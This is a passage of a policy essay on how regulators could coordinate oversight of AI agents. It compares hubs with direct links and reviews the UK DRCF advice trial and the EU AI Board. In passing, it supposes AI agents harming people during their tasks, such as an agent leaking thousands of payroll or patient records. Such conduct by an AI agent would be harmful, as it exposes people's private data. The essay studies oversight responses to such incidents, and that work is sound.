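A single regulator could act on the agent and the model at once. It would still need the labour inspectorate's help with the wages, unless it had also taken over employment law. Its staff may know little about payrolls, and if they are also testing models for help with biological weapons, they could take a long time to get to a leak at one haulage company. If the regulator restricts the model for everyone, it may also shut down thousands of harmless agents. The June export order had this effect on two Anthropic models.

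Two teams in the same organisation may not work together either. The European Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and ChatGPT now falls under both. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, thinks the main remaining gap is institutional. She recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments, Uuk reports.

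The coordinator does best here because the example includes a flaw shared by three organisations and a dispute over wages. If the company had caused the leak by giving the agent the wrong permissions, and someone else could have prepared the wages, the data protection authority's order would have been enough.

Under all three arrangements, nobody learns of a problem until the company notices it. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reports interviews with six German officials about oversight inside their agencies. Separate compliance units approved digital projects at set points, such as launch, and seldom followed them afterwards. The researchers recommend central coordination combined with continuous oversight by the departments that use the agents. Their sample is tiny, and they recruited it from a course that one of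 them coordinated, but an agent that passes a check at launch can clearly go wrong months later.

### What a hub saves and what it costs

Connecting *n* agencies directly to one another takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, while connecting each of them to a separate hub takes only *n*.

| Agencies | Direct pairs | Links through a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 13 | 78 | 13 |
| 15 | 105 | 15 |
| 27 | 351 | 27 |

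A hub saves only two links among the four agencies in the example, so they could probably coordinate by telephone instead. It saves 90 among Ireland's fifteen agencies, provided they stop dealing directly with one another.

A hub may also notice patterns sooner. Suppose that one flaw causes 40 reported incidents a year at random times, that each report is equally likely to go to any of four agencies, and that officials recognise a pattern at the third similar report. A hub that received all the reports would get its third after about 27 days on average. Without a hub, the first agency to collect three would take about 54 days. The hub would lose its lead of nearly four weeks if it took four weeks to pass on the warning.

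Messages between two agencies also have to go through the hub, which may have a backlog. If the hub loses its funding, or a minister tells it to hold back a report, all the agencies lose contact with one another at once. Letting agencies contact one another directly in emergencies would reduce their dependence on the hub but would mean keeping some of the old links.

A hub also needs working offices to connect. EU states had to name their AI authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national authorities. By March 2026 the European Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 states, as Marcelin reports. Both states had a listed contact point in only 28 of the 351 possible pairs, or 8%. Some of the other 19 states may have had a working authority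 that was missing from the list. But when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, it warned that delays in naming authorities could jeopardise the AI Act's application.

### The UK forum's advice service

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) has the longest record. The competition, data protection and communications regulators set it up in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in April 2021. A House of Lords committee called the forum "a small step" and worried it lacked robust ways to settle conflicts between regulators, according to IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*.

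The Netherlands, Ireland, Australia and Canada have since created similar forums. Cramer, in *Collaborative Oversight*, compared all five and found that none had yet regulated anything jointly. Cramer considers learning from one another their main strength. Such learning is useful, but it falls some way short of deciding linked questions together.

The DRCF's most ambitious project was a year-long trial of free, informal advice for firms whose AI or digital products fell under at least two of the four regulators. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that one regulator led each answer, but every regulator involved had to approve the text. A board of directors from all four met every two weeks to resolve problems.

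| | Result, April 2024 to March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Applications | 30 |
| Firms that received a full answer | 9 |
| Firms that received partial help | 11 |
| Target time for an answer | 8 weeks (56 days) |
| Actual time | 93 to 169 days |
| Total cost, including set-up | £1,269,248 |

The cost was about £63,000 for each of the 20 firms. A permanent service would be cheaper, because a fifth of the money went on setting up the trial. The DRCF also published eight anonymous case studies that other firms can use.

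An independent evaluation by the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services was favourable. Firms said they understood the rules better and had saved time and money, and one made Britain its priority market as a result. The regulators came to trust one another more. The evaluators recommended continuing the service on a modestly larger scale, with additions such as short joint projects on a single topic.

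The evaluation commissioned by the DRCF is the best published evidence on coordination among AI regulators, but it covers only part of the question. It relied on interviews, documents and feedback from people involved, and firms that receive free advice will tend to like it. Nobody measured whether the firms' products did less harm, but that was not the trial's purpose.

The four regulators in the trial were on good terms and their board met every fortnight, but they took between 1.7 and 3 times as long to respond as they had planned. Some of the delay had nothing to do with coordination, since firms asked unclear questions and some official guidance was unfinished. The rest came from differences in the regulators' approval procedures and attitudes to risk. The trial didn't compare them with a single regulator answering similar questions alone, so we can't tell how much time joint approval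 added. But the delays suggest that requiring every agency to approve a response would be far too slow for an AI agent that can leak 3,000 records in a night.

Since October 2025 the DRCF has concentrated on AI agents, through webinars, policy sessions and roundtables. This focus makes sense because an agent can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial and online safety law at once, as Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* explains in its summary of a DRCF paper. DRCF (2026) reports that firms told the regulators they still wanted coherence across regulators and worried about relying on a few model providers, whose failures could affect many firms. The forum's members can discuss this shared dependence, but none of them supervises the models themselves.

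### The European AI Board

The AI Act created the European Artificial Intelligence Board, with one representative from each member state. It advises and coordinates but can't order companies or national authorities to do anything. The European Commission lists ten board meetings between September 2024 and November 2026, about one every three months.

The Board's most useful product for linked risks is probably a joint document with the EU's medical device experts, which explains how the AI Act and the medical device rules work together. A manufacturer that has to follow both can now read one set of answers. The Board has also endorsed two voluntary codes of practice as adequate ways to comply with parts of the Act, one for general-purpose models and one for labelling AI-generated content. Its other publications mostly concern technical standards.

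On 18 November 2026 the AI Board's members discussed recent AI incidents and how states were applying the Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), they also endorsed new rules under which they will elect a chair for a two-year term. This should provide more continuity than having member states take turns, as they did before, but it gives the Board no new powers.

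The Commission, not the Board, is following up the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. News of these requests came about four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Several campaign groups and members of the European Parliament have urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what developers report, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

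Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the Board. It has done the work of an advisory body, so it would be unfair to blame it for not stopping incidents. A fairer criticism is that it was designed to meet quarterly, and an incident can start and end long before the next meeting.

### Signs of failure

Three problems from the water reforms should be visible within a year or two of creating an AI coordinator.

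| Sign | How to check | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The body has no powers or money | Ask whom it can give orders to, and how many staff it employs | Thailand's Ping committee |
| Agencies keep all their old duties | Count the reports a firm has to file about one incident, before and after the reform | Mongolia's ministries and basin agencies |
| Officials count plans instead of harms | Look for a figure on harm in the annual report | The UN's indicator for integrated water management |

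The DRCF risks the last problem. Its *Annual Reports* page presents research, events and papers as its achievements for 2025/26. Its plan for the following year includes research on consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a review of the measures for managing those risks (DRCF, 2026). The review could bring it closer to measuring results. Attitudes are a poor guide to results, because people can feel safer while harm increases.

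### Measuring success

Better measures would follow what happens to people and how quickly agencies respond:

- the time from the first report of an incident to the first order that limits the harm
- the share of incidents caused by a flaw that some agency already knew about
- the share of disputes between agencies that the coordinator settles by its deadline
- the money lost and the number of people harmed in each field, including fields outside the agency that acted
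- the number of harmless systems that agencies halt by mistake

The second measure most closely reflects the purpose of coordination. If the hospital's agent leaks patients' records a month after the haulage company reported the same weakness, the system has failed, even if it held many meetings.

Judging a reform by the number of reported incidents would be misleading, much as better monitoring made some European rivers look worse. Suppose 100 incidents occur in the year before a reform and firms report 20% of them. The next year, only 80 incidents occur, but a better reporting channel raises the reporting rate to 50%. Reports double from 20 to 40, although incidents have fallen by a fifth.

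Officials could estimate the reporting rate by auditing a random sample of firms. They could also run drills in which a tester reports a made-up incident to one agency, then records how long the report takes to reach the others and whether anyone decides what to do. A drill would cost far less than £63,000, and officials could repeat it every few months.

A government could test whether a coordinator improves outcomes by letting sectors join at different times, ideally in random order, and comparing those that have joined with those still waiting. The comparison would understate the effect if a warning from one sector also protected firms in the others, which is one of a coordinator's aims.
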